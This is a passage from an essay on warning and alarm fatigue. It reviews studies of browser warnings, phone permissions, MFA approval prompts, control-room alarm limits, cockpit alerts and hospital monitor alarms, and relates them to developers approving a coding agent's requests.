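Responses to malware warnings are stronger evidence against fatigue as the main explanation. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues (2014) examined 3.9 million malware warnings in Chrome. People clicked through 25.4% of warnings about websites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings about new ones, although the warnings looked the same. In a survey of 1,397 people, participants said a well-known site was unlikely to contain malware, so the warning was probably a mistake. They did not seem to realize that criminals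 can compromise a reputable site.

The daily click-through rate for malware warnings also varied between 7% and 37%, which is hard to attribute to a gradual loss of attention. In February 2013, a compromised advertising network triggered warnings on popular websites, including YouTube. News outlets advised people to heed them, and click-through fell from 15% to 8% until the warnings disappeared from those sites. Almuhimedi and colleagues could not fully explain the daily variation, which did not match changes in the share of warnings about previously visited sites. Still, people must have noticed something about the situation to respond so differently to the same page.

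### Better understanding or better steering

Firefox's certificate warning had a much lower click-through rate than Chrome's, so Google tried Firefox's design in its own browser. In the 2014 experiment, Felt and colleagues randomly assigned Chrome users to one of seven warnings, which appeared 130,754 times in total. People clicked through 67.9% of the ordinary Chrome warnings and 56.1% of those that copied Firefox's. Adding a picture of a policeman or a criminal staring at the user made almost no difference, though earlier research had suggested that images of watching eyes make people behave more responsibly.

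An extra click made little difference either. Of the people who clicked "I Understand the Risks" in the Firefox copy, 98% also clicked the button it revealed. In the real Firefox, about 15% of those who reached a further dialog with more technical information turned back. The inhibitive attractors described earlier worked better, perhaps because they directed people to decisive text instead of only requiring another click.

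Design explained 12 to 20 points of the 37-point gap between the two browsers, including an estimate for that last dialog. Chrome's next warning drew on research about wording and layout. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) replaced the old warning's technical language with the headline "Your connection is not private" and a short sentence about attackers stealing information. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, because the layout steers people toward one answer even if they don't read the text.

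Short online surveys, which collected 7,537 responses, tested whether people understood the wording. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49% correctly chose "A hacker might read your email" over "Your computer might get malware", compared with 38% for the old Chrome text. But with only two options, random guessing would have produced about 50%. When asked which information was at risk, most people who saw the new text chose "all of the above", even though an attack on a connection to a bank's website does not expose the documents on the user's computer.

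With every browser's warning text, people rated an attack as more likely when the warning interrupted online banking than when it interrupted a film. This is sensible, because banks seldom misconfigure their websites, and it suggests that people can to some extent judge how likely a false alarm is without understanding the technical details.

A field experiment then separated the new words from the new layout:

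| Text | Layout | Adherence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

With about 4,000 warnings in each group, the 1.2-point difference between the two texts could easily be due to chance. The new layout raised adherence by 26 points. When Google released the grey version to everybody, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and four months later it was still 61%. In an experiment with 1,276 people, Malkin (2017) also found that most of the messages designed to nudge people away from a faulty connection had no detectable effect.

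Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted comprehension but got adherence. Whether the redesign improved anyone's decisions is unknown, because the telemetry again could not identify real attacks. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues judged their dialogs by whether they widened the gap between acceptance of fake and genuine software. If the Chrome layout made people turn back from attacks and harmless errors equally, it would fail that test. It would still protect more people from attack, but it would also turn more people away from harmless websites.

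Layout can also steer people against their own interests. In a classroom experiment on website privacy choices, Machuletz and Böhme (*Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, 2019) found that people who saw a highlighted default button accepted cookies for more purposes than a control group did. They were also less able to recall their choice and regretted it more often. Because layout can change what inattentive people choose, a rise in adherence after a redesign is poor evidence that people are paying more attention.

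The lasting effect in Chrome seems to conflict with the three-week phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, in which adherence to a static warning fell steeply. How often people saw warnings could explain the difference. The students in the experiment saw nearly five per weekday, while most Chrome users saw at most one certificate warning a month.

### Reasons people gave on the spot

Telemetry records what users click but not why. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings* (2018), Reeder, Felt and colleagues asked over 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings as they encountered them. This method, called experience sampling, relies less on people's memory of quick decisions than a later survey would.

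People gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring a warning, depending on the situation. The researchers found no dominant failure, such as habituation, that prevented good decisions. They concluded that designers would have to correct a range of smaller misunderstandings.

This fits the finding that people trust familiar websites over malware warnings. But people who clicked by reflex may give a plausible reason when asked, and survey volunteers may have been more attentive than people who closed the questionnaire. By 2018, Chrome also stored people's answers for a week, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings than in 2013. The study gives good reason to doubt that habituation dominates responses to rare browser warnings, but it does not show how people would respond to frequent ones.

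### Dialogs that look like licence agreements

A much larger experiment did find signs of habituation in ordinary use. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, tested twelve versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool, using a 2 × 2 × 3 design. Polite requests and buttons that made the decision sound voluntary lowered the rate of consent, although social psychologists had found that politeness makes people more likely to agree.

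Böhme and Köpsell found that the more a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more people accepted it blindly. People have years of practice at agreeing to licence agreements, which usually appear during installation and must be accepted before the program will run. The researchers used response time and visits to the online help page as signs of careful thought. They suggest that politeness slightly increased acceptance, but that a larger decline in reflexive acceptance outweighed this effect.

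This resembles the carry-over that Vance and colleagues later found from harmless score boxes to a request for the user's location. An advantage of the earlier experiment is that its participants had acquired their habits in ordinary life. But the researchers could not observe that experience, and they only presume that licence agreements were responsible. People may also have learned that they must accept dialogs of this kind to continue, which would be a habit and not habituation.

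### Permission requests on phones

Before a user installed an app, early versions of Android listed all the permissions the app requested. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 others in a laboratory. About 17% of participants in each study paid attention to the permissions during an installation. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a presentation that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

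Repetition can't have made people consciously stop reading a message they had never noticed, though they may have learned to skip the whole screen. The list also appeared at a bad time, after people had chosen an app and when most of them just wanted to install it. It described what the app could do, but not when or why.

Asking at the moment of use would supply that context, but asking every time is impractical. In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera and colleagues modified the phones of 36 people to record each time an app used a protected resource. Asking every time, even if limited to sensitive resources, would have produced more than 200 requests an hour, five times the rate that the developer in the opening example faced.

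When shown examples of what their apps had done, at least 80% of the participants would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third. Their choices depended largely on whether they expected the app to need the information at that moment. A system that asks only once can't account for this, because someone who lets a map app see her location while she is driving may not want it to do so at night.

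### Fewer requests

In 2015, Android began asking for sensitive permissions at the time of use, and it saves the answer. Browsers similarly have to decide how long to save a user's choice to accept a faulty certificate. If Chrome doesn't save the choice, it keeps repeating a warning she considers a false alarm, but if it saves the choice indefinitely, one mistake during an attack could leave her exposed from then on.

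Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, compared six periods for storing a user's answer to a certificate warning, in an experiment covering 1.6 million warnings. They measured adherence and the "regret rate", which is how often people who had clicked through a warning turned back when they saw it again after the stored answer expired.

| How long Chrome remembered the answer | Adherence rate | Regret rate |
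|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56% | 16% |
| One day | 63% | 16% |
| Three days | 67% | 17% |
| One week | 70% | 21% |
| One month | 74% | 26% |
| Three months | 75% | 26% |

Google chose to store exceptions for one week because the researchers did not want the regret rate to rise by more than five points. After the release, adherence was 72% and the regret rate was 18%. Chrome also deletes a stored exception as soon as the website presents a valid certificate, so an exception made on a compromised network may not last the full week.

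The gain in adherence is nearly as large as the gain from redesigning the whole warning, but people may not have become more careful. Suppose people heed 56 of 100 warnings and ignore 44. If stored answers eliminate 20 of the warnings they would have ignored, they heed 56 of the remaining 80, or 70%, with no change in attention. They still benefit from 20 fewer interruptions. Weinberger and Felt hope that fewer false alarms will make people trust the remaining warnings more, but their figures can't separate that effect from the effect of removing warnings people would have ignored.

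The same arithmetic affects comparisons between browsers. Firefox saved exceptions permanently by default, so a user who turned back from one faulty site and visited a second one nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and up to 90% in Chrome. This probably explains part of the gap that remained after Google copied Firefox's design. It also makes field rates hard to compare with laboratory rates, because experimenters fix the number of repetitions.

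Most people did not want the notifications that websites asked to send. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2021) reports that notifications accounted for 74% of Chrome's permission requests, and that people granted only 10% of notification requests on computers and 21% on Android. In February 2020, Chrome introduced a quieter request, which replaces the usual box with a less obtrusive indicator for people who usually refuse and for websites whose requests most people refuse. In a test with more than 40 million users, it cut unnecessary responses by up to 30%, while the rate of granting fell by less than 5%.

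Quieter requests suit notifications because ignoring one is harmless, but they would be a poor choice for an agent that can't continue without an answer. Using other people's refusals to decide which requests should interrupt the user is more widely useful, though it can fail when most people refuse something that a minority needs.

Vendors have also started to withdraw permissions that people no longer use. Android has done this since 2020 for apps that people haven't opened for a few months. In October 2025, Google announced that Chrome would remove notification permission from websites that send many notifications but get little response. It said that people interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications. Removing an old permission corrects a careless approval without asking the user to review it, but it can only prevent future harm.

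Google still adds warnings when it considers the danger serious enough. Also in October 2025, it announced that from October 2026 Chrome would by default ask before opening a public website for the first time over an unencrypted connection. In its tests, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week, partly because Chrome does not keep repeating them for sites people visit regularly. Before making the warning the default, Google estimated how often people would see it, as Akhawe and Felt had recommended in 2013.

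### Approving a login on a phone

Many organizations ask people to confirm a login by tapping "approve" on their phones. This protects an account whose password has leaked, as long as the owner refuses logins she did not start. Some people have approved such logins, especially after several prompts in a row.

An unexpected prompt looks the same as the one an employee approves every morning. In her experience, every earlier prompt was genuine, so habituation, habit and a reasonable expectation all incline her to approve this one. She may also be in a meeting or half asleep. If prompts keep coming after she refuses them, she may decide the system is faulty and approve one to make it stop. A more striking design would not necessarily help in that case, because she has noticed the prompt but misunderstood it.

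Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, if 10,000 employees each received one unexpected prompt, about 100 would let somebody else into their accounts. The figure doesn't measure how many would approve after repeated prompts.

Number matching prevents people from approving a login with just a tap. The login screen displays a short number, and the owner has to type it into her phone. If she didn't start the login, she doesn't have that screen in front of her, so she can't approve it by reflex. The retyping dialogs described earlier also demand effort, but they display the text that people have to copy, whereas the number appears on the login screen.

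In October 2022, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* recommended number matching as an interim measure for organizations that couldn't yet adopt phishing-resistant logins, such as those with physical security keys. An attacker could still persuade an employee to enter a number, so the method is much better at preventing reflexive approvals than deception. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for login approvals in its Authenticator app in May 2023.

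Number matching works because the user only has to confirm that she started the login, which she can do by typing the number on her screen. When an agent that a developer started asks to delete a database, she has to work out whether the command is safe. Typing a matching number would only prove that she was at her computer.

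## Alarm limits in control rooms and cockpits

Browser makers have tried to interrupt people less often. Refineries, chemical plants and power stations go further, with numerical limits on how many alarms one operator should receive. The operator watches the temperatures, pressures and levels in part of the plant from a console, and steps in when the automatic controls can't cope. IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, defines an alarm as a sign of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that needs no action isn't an alarm, however informative it is.

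### The explosion at Milford Haven

The limits grew out of an accident at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the plant, and the operators tried to keep one of its units running. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated and listed several failures in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, the screens gave no overview of the process, and staff kept trying to run the unit when they should have shut it down. There were also too many alarms for the operators to respond to effectively.

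According to HSE's full investigation report, the two operators received 275 alarms in the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.3 seconds. Nearly nine in ten of the alarms on the system were high priority, so the priority levels gave the operators little help in deciding which to answer first.

In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) describe an earlier study in which Reising and two colleagues filmed operators during realistic simulator training and estimated that responding to one alarm took about 49 seconds on average. At that pace, the two operators who faced 275 alarms could have dealt with about 26 of them. Some of the alarms were probably repeats that needed only a glance, but the operators would have had to work about ten times as fast to answer them all.

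Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes three principles from HSE. Operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest. There should be no more alarms than an operator can effectively monitor. The ultimate safety of the plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. Later research for HSE concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry and preventable.

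### The published limits

Bransby and Jenkinson (1998), in *Alarming performance*, presented a survey of alarm management at chemical and power plants, which they carried out for HSE. HSE's figures put the average at about five alarms every ten minutes. In 1999, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British-based industry body, published a guide known as EEMUA 191. It rates the average number of alarms per operator in normal running:

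| Alarms in ten minutes | Rating |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 | Very likely to be acceptable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding |
| 5 to 10 | Likely to be over-demanding |
| More than 10 | Very likely to be unacceptable |

Reising and Montgomery added the rating for 2 to 5 alarms, because the guide had left that range without one.

EEMUA 191 allows more alarms after a major upset, such as the sudden shutdown of a unit. Fewer than 10 in the first ten minutes should be manageable, unless several of them need a complicated response. Between 20 and 100 alarms are hard to cope with, and with more than 100, the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was about 128 alarms per ten minutes.

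Two later standards use similar figures. The International Society of Automation published ISA-18.2 in 2009, and Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) calls the international standard IEC 62682 its sister document. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, all three publications give 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes, as the most an operator can manage in the long run. Emerson, which makes control systems, gives a typical target of one or two every ten minutes and recommends action above three.

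An average can hide short bursts, so plants also track alarm floods, periods in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. In IChemE's definition, a flood might begin when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and it ends when the rate falls below five. Because the thresholds differ, a rate hovering around ten counts as one flood rather than several. Emerson's target is less than 1% of the time in flood, or about seven minutes in a 12-hour shift.

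About 80% of alarms are meant to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. At two alarms every ten minutes, a 12-hour shift would bring 144 alarms, about seven of them high priority. An operator can remember to put those seven first, but operators at Milford Haven could not tell from the priorities which alarms should come first.

### How well operator studies support the limits

The limits began largely as informed opinion. In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates*, engineer David Strobhar says the EEMUA figures were generally consensus estimates, which ISA-18.2 essentially reused. Chemical Engineering likewise attributes the targets largely to the practical experience of the companies on the committees.

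The 49-second estimate came later than the limit for upsets but is consistent with it. Reising and Montgomery combine the estimate with research suggesting that people should not be busy more than 80% of the time. Dividing 49 seconds by 0.8 gives about 61 seconds per alarm, or roughly ten alarms in ten minutes.

Researchers at Louisiana State University tested the limits more directly, with funding from an industry consortium. Strobhar and Craig Harvey, who led the work, describe it in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. Students ran a simulated pipeline in ten-minute sessions. They responded equally fast with one, two, five or ten alarms per session, but more slowly with 20. Grouping the alarms by priority reduced the slowdown. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room operators* (2015) concludes from such results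 that the rate shouldn't exceed one alarm a minute.

The next experiment used professionals and higher alarm rates. In *Performance of control room operators in alarm management*, Buddaraju, Harvey and Knapp (2011) analysed data from 25 pipeline and refinery operators who worked through hour-long simulations. The operators received 15 to 30 alarms every ten minutes, divided among the three priorities in roughly the recommended proportions. Strobhar and Harvey report that the average time per alarm rose from 19 seconds at the lowest rate to almost 26 at the highest. At that rate a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so a queue began to form. The operators kept up with high- and medium-priority alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones. In his thesis of the same name, Buddaraju (2011) found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms every ten minutes.

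Professionals also repeated part of the student experiment. With ten alarms in ten minutes, they did about as well as the students, but with 20 they were about twice as fast as the students. Their training made a difference only when they were busy, so watching an operator in a quiet hour would reveal little about how she would manage in an emergency.

Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the published limits are conservative, so operators at a plant that meets them should be able to keep up. But the participants only had to answer alarms, while real operators also adjust the process, talk to colleagues and keep records. Strobhar and Harvey acknowledge this and argue that an alarm limit has little meaning unless it also specifies the operators' other work.

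The experiments support a limit of around ten alarms in ten minutes better than they support the stricter limits for normal running. If response times are the same at one alarm and at ten, they give no reason to prefer a limit of one. The lower limit would have to be justified by the operator's other work or by effects that take longer than an hour to appear.

Plants can meet the limit for normal operation, but alarm floods are harder to prevent. Reising and Montgomery collected records from 37 consoles at plants belonging to a consortium on abnormal situations. The median console had 1.77 alarms every ten minutes, and about a third averaged fewer than one. Yet 35 had ten-minute periods with 31 to 50 alarms, and the other two may have had no serious upset during the study. Twenty-four had at least one period with more than 100 alarms. The consoles were not typical, because companies more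 often had data for those that performed well.

### Alarm rationalization

Plants reduce alarms through a review called rationalization. Engineers and experienced operators go through the list of possible alarms and decide which ones the operator needs. In outline, the review works like this:

1. **Action:** The team asks what the operator should do when the alarm sounds. If there is nothing to do, the event can go into a log or onto a status display.
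2. **Consequence:** If there is an action, the team works out what happens when the operator misses the alarm, from a spoiled batch to an explosion.
3. **Time:** The team estimates how long the operator has to act, including the time needed to notice the alarm and find the cause. If that is too short, the alarm has to sound earlier or an automatic system has to act instead.
4. **Priority:** Severe consequences and little time give an alarm high priority.
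5. **Grouping and suppression:** The team combines alarms that share a cause and suppresses those that mean nothing in the plant's current state.
6. **Records and follow-up:** The team writes down its reasons, then checks which alarms still sound most often.

Suppose a pump stops and sets off separate alarms for the pump, low flow, low pressure and a falling tank level. The operator then has to answer four alarms for one fault. If the control system recognizes that the pump has stopped, it can display the pump alarm and suppress the resulting flow and pressure alarms. It should probably keep the level alarm, because the tank may need a separate response. When staff stop the pump for maintenance, the system can suppress the pump, flow and pressure alarms.

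At one plant that Reising and Montgomery call Site D, rationalization cut the average alarm rate by about a third, even though the number of possible alarms rose by nearly 20%. Over the next two years and part of a third, staff reviewed the most frequent alarms every month:

| Stage | Alarms remaining, as a share of the original rate |
|---|---|
| After rationalization | About 67% |
| After one year of monthly reviews | About 34% |
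| After two years | About 14% |
| Partway through the third year | About 6% |

A plant can monitor more things and still disturb its operators less, because the number of alarms they hear depends on how often each one sounds. A few badly set alarms can cause most of the activations. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing from an oil and gas group on human performance, describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the alarm activity. At Reising and Montgomery's Site C, alarm rates were still high after ten years of rationalization, then fell by about 75% in six months once staff began routinely tracking and fixing the most frequent alarms.

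These are success stories that companies volunteered, without comparison groups, and Honeywell, which sells control systems, ran the study. Site C still had high alarm rates after major upsets. Fixing an alarm that sounds repeatedly in normal running doesn't help much when one failure sets off a hundred different alarms. Reising and Montgomery think that preventing alarm floods will require suppressing alarms according to the state of the plant.

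Removing alarms can also deprive operators of information. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* warns that companies struggle to cut alarms while preserving operators' understanding of what the plant is doing. Stanton's *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* reports that alarm reduction had worked less well than people expected. In his experiments, how well people detected important alarms depended on how fast alarms appeared, but not on the share that were important. In the X-ray searches described earlier, by contrast, people missed more targets when targets were rare. If Stanton's result holds in real control rooms, removing unimportant alarms helps mainly because alarms then appear more slowly.

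### Overload and habituation

The alarm limits mainly protect against overload, which develops within minutes. An overloaded operator may want to investigate every alarm but doesn't have time. Once the flood ends, she can work normally again, apart from any tiredness. Habituation can build up over weeks, even when alarms are infrequent enough to leave plenty of time for each one. An operator who receives one alarm every ten minutes is at the edge of the best EEMUA band, but after 15 shifts of 12 hours she has heard 1,080 of them.

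The gas plant at Longford, Australia, where explosions in September 1998 killed two people and injured eight, appears to have had both problems. HPOG reports that operators routinely ignored 300 to 400 alarms a day, and that one incident produced 8,500. The daily figure averages two or three alarms every ten minutes, just above EEMUA's manageable range even if one person received them all. The professionals in the Louisiana study coped with several times as many for an hour. Lack of time therefore seems a poor explanation for the routine neglect at Longford, though it would explain missed alarms in a burst of thousands well.

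This still doesn't prove that the operators had habituated. If most alarms required no action, operators had good reason to ignore them, which is consistent with the cost argument. Stanton also describes how operators tend to acknowledge an alarm that keeps switching on and off before they find its source, and a dangerous condition can develop meanwhile. This reflex resembles careless approval, because pressing the acknowledge button stops the noise just as pressing "approve" clears a dialog.

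A plant could rule out overload by running a seeded test during quiet hours, once in an operator's first month and again a year later. Any decline between the two tests would have to come from habituation, reasoned disregard or another slow change.

### How cockpits rank and suppress alerts

Cockpit rules rely on ranking alerts and making them clear, rather than limiting their number. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, quotes the federal rule on cockpit alerts. The rule requires alerts to give crews the information they need to choose the right action. Crews must also be able to detect and understand alerts in all foreseeable conditions, including when several appear at once.

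The same rule ranks alerts by urgency. It uses "warning" only for the highest rank, which requires the crew to notice and respond immediately. A caution requires them to notice immediately but respond later, and an advisory requires them to notice and perhaps respond later. Warnings are red, and cautions are amber or yellow. An engine fire calls for a warning, while the loss of a backup system might call for only an advisory.

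Many airliners also suppress less urgent alerts during the fast part of the take-off run and the early climb, and again close to landing. Braking hard at high speed to abandon a take-off can be more dangerous than carrying a minor fault into the air. An alert suppressed during take-off appears once the aircraft has climbed clear of the ground. This delay fits the earlier rule for delaying a warning, because little harm is likely to be done in that minute and the pilots will be better able to respond afterwards.

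The rule also restricts how pilots can silence a malfunctioning alert. The control must not be so easy to reach that pilots could operate it by accident or by habitual reflex, and the cockpit must show clearly that the alert is off. Software makers could apply the same idea to a setting that turns off approval requests.

When several faults occur together, the central alerting system on many airliners lists them by urgency, and on Airbus aircraft it also displays the steps for dealing with each one. Manufacturers set the order in advance so the crew doesn't have to work it out under stress. But even a correctly ordered list may not show the faults' common cause. In 2009, the probes that measure airspeed became blocked on Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 that then crashed into the Atlantic. French investigators concluded that the series of failure messages didn't help the crew diagnose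 the blockage quickly or connect the messages with the right procedure.

### The 737 MAX accidents

On each of three Boeing 737 MAX flights, two of which crashed, one faulty sensor set off several alerts. The sensor measures the angle at which air meets the wing, and its false high reading led the aircraft to behave as if its nose were dangerously high. The stick shaker vibrated the captain's control column, and alerts reported that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about speed and altitude. Meanwhile, the automatic system MCAS kept adjusting the tail to push the nose down.

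The crew of the first flight, in October 2018, counteracted the movements several times before the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric control of the tail. The problem returned when he reconnected it, so he disconnected it again. The crew also worked through three checklists and landed safely. The next crew to fly the same aircraft, on Lion Air flight 610, faced similar alerts. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered nearly all of these inputs but did not fully counter the last few, and all 189 people aboard died.

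In March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, but the nose was already trimmed too far down. The flight data suggest the switches were no longer in the cutout position about 32 seconds before impact. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people aboard died.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unwanted movement of the tail and respond immediately. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor reading, so the test pilots didn't also have to deal with the stick shaker and the other alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety assessment had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect a crew's response.

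In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft:

- Require Boeing to consider every alert that could accompany such a failure on the 737 MAX, and to improve the design, procedures or training where necessary.
- Require the same of manufacturers of other large American-certified aircraft.
- Tell foreign regulators about the problem.
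- Develop sound methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond to failures.
- Write those methods into the certification rules.
- Develop design standards for tools that help crews identify a failure and prioritize their actions.
- Require such tools on large aircraft.

The NTSB based these recommendations on preliminary findings, and its evidence doesn't show that fewer alerts alone would have saved either aircraft. Training, experience and the design of MCAS also affected what the crews could do. The argument about testing is stronger, because Boeing tested the response to one symptom in isolation, while the pilots faced it together with several others. A company that tests an approval dialog on people with nothing else on their screens could make a similar mistake.

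### Applying the limits to approval requests

The developer who receives forty approval requests an hour gets nearly seven every ten minutes. EEMUA would rate that rate as likely to be over-demanding for a trained operator in normal running, though it is below the flood threshold. If she spent 19 to 26 seconds on each request, as the professionals did on each alarm, she would need 13 to 17 minutes an hour. At 49 seconds each, she would need about 33 minutes. These times come from simulated plants, and reading a command could be quicker or slower, but they suggest how much time a serious review might take.

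The same alarm rate is probably harder on a developer approving a coding agent's requests than on an operator. Monitoring is the operator's job, and operators have training, written procedures and other instruments for checking an alarm. The developer has her own task to do and may have only the request to judge by. A plant also has a list of possible alarms, so engineers can decide in advance what each one means, while a coding agent can propose a command that nobody has seen before.

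A single agent is easier to handle than a refinery in one respect, because it stops and waits for an answer, while a refinery keeps sending alarms whether or not anyone responds. A developer supervising one agent is therefore more likely to become habituated or impatient than to face a flood of requests. If she runs ten agents at once, their requests can pile up as alarms do, and the flood threshold becomes more relevant.

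Alarm rationalization applies to an agent's approval requests better than the numerical limits do. For each kind of request, the agent's developers can ask whether a user would ever refuse it, what would happen if she approved it wrongly, and whether she would have the time and information to judge it. A request to list a folder would usually fail the first test. The priority split is harder to apply, because an operator can leave a low-priority alarm until later, but even a trivial approval request halts the agent. A request that would count as low priority in a control room may work better as a log entry.

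HSE's principle that safety shouldn't ultimately rely on an operator's response applies however many requests arrive. A separate backup that the agent can't delete would protect the customers' records whether the developer approved the command because she was overloaded, had stopped reading, or, like Grigorev, had misunderstood what it would do.

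## Alarm and alert counts in hospitals

Hospital staff deal with two main kinds of warning. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or blood oxygen leaves a set range, but the nurse can carry on with other work. Prescribing software shows an alert when a doctor orders a drug that might harm the patient. Drug alerts often interrupt the order, so they are closer to an AI agent's approval requests than monitor alarms are.

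### How many bedside alarms are real

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day.

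A nurse with two such patients would hear about 2.6 alarms every ten minutes from them alone, a rate that is possibly over-demanding for a plant operator under the EEMUA guide. She would also hear alarms from her colleagues' patients. With 16 occupied beds in earshot, the total would be about 21 every ten minutes, twice the level at which an alarm flood begins in a control room.

Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances against the heart tracings, other monitor signals and medical records. They judged 88.8% of them to be false.

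| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation (chaotic activity in the lower chambers) | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a run of fast beats from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a similar run at 50 to 100 beats a minute) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause (three seconds without a beat) | 2,239 | 88% |
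| Ventricular bradycardia (slow beats from the lower chambers) | 1,260 | 97% |

The checked alarms were only about 3% of all audible alarms, and 45% of the checked alarms came from one patient. That patient's heartbeat produced a weak signal in most of the ECG leads, so the monitor kept missing beats. Even if all 5,725 of that patient's alarms were false, at least 79% of the other patients' checked alarms were false too.

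Even when an alarm was real, the patient often didn't need treatment either. One patient had 334 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, which an implanted device stopped each time. The monitors detected 168 more in other patients, but only 12 of these lasted 30 seconds or longer, and guidelines don't recommend drug treatment for shorter episodes. All 12 were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. So about 1 in 320 of the 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia signaled one of these life-threatening episodes.

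Many of the alarms came from adjustable settings. The hospital had made the alert for accelerated ventricular rhythm audible, although the condition needs no treatment and the manufacturer's default was a silent message. Only a third of patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody adjusted the limits for that patient.

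These counts are very informative about the alarms' predictive value, but they don't measure how nurses responded. A unit's counts could be identical whether its nurses checked every alarm or none. Drew and colleagues also started from alarms, so they could not tell how many emergencies the monitors missed.

### How quickly nurses respond

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours with cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital to measure how they responded to alarms. Reviewers judged whether each alarm was accurate and whether it was actionable, meaning that staff intervened or consulted a colleague, or should have.

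In intensive care, 76% of alarms about the patients' condition were accurate but only 13% were actionable. On an ordinary ward, the figures were 39% and 1%. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms in intensive care, of which 95% were accurate and 1% were actionable. More accurate sensors would not have reduced these alarms much, because most of the ones that needed no action were already accurate.

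The researchers then looked at potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. They grouped these by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours, and measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
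|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long in the highest group as in the lowest. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The highest groups contained only 27 and 58 alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were.

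Bonafide and colleagues say that alarm fatigue could explain the pattern. Slow responses could also cause the pointless alarms, because a loose sensor keeps setting off alarms until somebody fixes it, so a nurse who is slow for any reason will accumulate more of them. The count also covered only the same patient's alarms, so a nurse who had learned that one child's monitor was unreliable would produce this result while staying alert to everyone else.

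Nurses outside the room also had little information about each alarm. Most alarms about a patient's condition sent a text to the nurse's phone with only the room number and the word "monitor". She had to walk to the room to learn more, which is a lot of effort for each check when 1 alarm in 100 is actionable. A developer can read the command in the approval request itself.

A later video study by Bonafide's team covered 11,745 alarms, of which 50 were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to others in 10.4 minutes. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* adds that they took 6.3 minutes when no relative was at the bedside and 11.7 minutes when one was. Both differences seem to reflect nurses' judgement about urgency, since lethal rhythms need immediate attention and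 a parent at the bedside can call for help.

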